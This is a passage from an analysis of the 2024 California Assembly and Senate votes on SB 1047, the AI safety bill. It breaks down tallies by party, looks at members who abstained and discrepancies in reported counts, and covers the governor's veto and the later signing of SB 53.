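Senators do not present their own bills on the Assembly floor, so Steve Bennett, a Democrat from Ventura, presented SB 1047. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) places the debate and vote between 3:33 and 3:48 p.m., so they took about 15 minutes at most. Devon Mathis, a Republican, spoke for the bill. The Associated Press reported that he wanted large technology companies to follow at least some rules, and that he mentioned the danger of power and water systems failing.

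The Journal lists the votes by name but not by party. The Assembly had 79 members that day and one vacant seat:

| | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 15 |

The Republicans who voted yes were Mathis and Marie Waldron. The Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Low was running for Eshoo's seat in Congress and Rivas for Cárdenas's, and both incumbents had signed the letter asking for a veto. That may be a coincidence. Laura Friedman, who was running for a different House seat, voted yes.

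Irwin had voted for the bill in the Privacy Committee in June. Of the other seven members who voted yes there, six voted yes again on the floor, and Liz Ortega was absent. The three Republicans who had not voted in committee, Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, all voted no. Patterson's main objection in June had been that the bill was rushed, but he still voted no ten weeks later.

Ortega and Sabrina Cervantes, both Democrats, were on leave because of illness, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The other 13 members who did not vote were:

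- **Democrats:** Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua
- **Republicans:** Phillip Chen, Megan Dahle, Bill Essayli, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey

The 13 members who did not vote on SB 1047 all have a recorded vote on the next bill, AB 2146. Any who missed the SB 1047 vote could probably have added theirs later, so most seem to have chosen not to take a side. Not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no, but lets a member avoid openly opposing a colleague.

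The Assembly passed three other AI bills that afternoon without a no vote: SB 892, on risk standards for AI that the state buys; SB 926, on intimate deepfakes; and SB 942, on ways to identify AI-generated content. Some members voted against SB 1047, which suggests that they objected to its approach and not to regulating AI in general.

### Why some reports gave different counts

Some early reports gave lower totals than 48 to 16, most likely because the Assembly lets members add their votes after the presiding officer announces a result, as long as the outcome stays the same.

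Other bills that afternoon show how much difference this can make. In the CalMatters transcript, the presiding officer announces 49 to 0 for SB 897, a school transfer bill, and 53 to 0 for SB 902, a firearms bill. The Journal records both as 76 to 0. Noes can also appear late. He announces 54 to 0 for what was evidently SB 895, but the Journal records 72 to 2.

*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the vote as 49 to 15, but the official result was 48 to 16. Late votes do not explain the difference, because both counts total 64. A member could have switched sides after the announcement, but the Journal normally prints such changes, as it did when Irwin switched from yes to no on SB 895. It prints none for SB 1047, so Wiener's office probably made a mistake.

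### The Senate vote and the change since May

On August 29 the Senate voted to accept all the Assembly's changes since May, by an official count of 30 to 9. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the count as 29 to 9. A late vote may explain the discrepancy, since only the number of ayes differs.

| | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
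| May 21 | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| August 29 | 30 | 9 | 1 |

In May, one senator voted no and seven did not vote, so at least one of the nine noes in August came from a senator who had previously voted yes. The vote totals do not identify the senators who changed their votes.

The Senate had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans when it voted 30 to 9 in August, because Marie Alvarado-Gil had left the Democratic Party for the Republicans earlier that month. The result looks like a party-line vote in which every Republican voted no and one Democrat did not vote. But Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan. If any Republican voted yes, at least one Democrat must have voted no.

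Neither the senators' names nor their reasons are clear. In April, Republican Roger Niello objected that California could not prevent a catastrophe alone, and none of the later amendments addressed his objection. Scott Wilk, also a Republican, came around to supporting the bill that month.

The extra noes probably came from senators who had paid little attention in May but now knew that a no vote would please a large part of the industry, and that prominent Democrats also opposed the bill. The changes to the bill are unlikely to explain them. The Assembly had made the bill stricter in some ways, such as by requiring audits, but had also removed the Division, the perjury penalty and most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm. A senator who accepted the May version because it seemed good for safety might have thought the new one too weak, but nearly all public criticism in August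 was that the bill went too far.

### Short of two-thirds in the Assembly

Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in each house, which is 27 of 40 senators (California State Senate, *Senate Supplemental File*, 2024) and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 1047 received 30 votes in the Senate, three more than an override requires, and 48 in the Assembly, six fewer.

The bill's supporters in the Assembly could have reached the number needed to override a veto by winning over six of the nine Democrats who had not voted. But this would have been hard, because some members who supported the bill would not have voted to override a governor of their own party. The August votes therefore left the decision to Newsom.

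### To the governor

The enrolled bill is dated September 3. The legislature delivered it to Newsom at 3 p.m. on September 9, leaving him three weeks to decide.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. A year later he signed Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Wiener's office in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.
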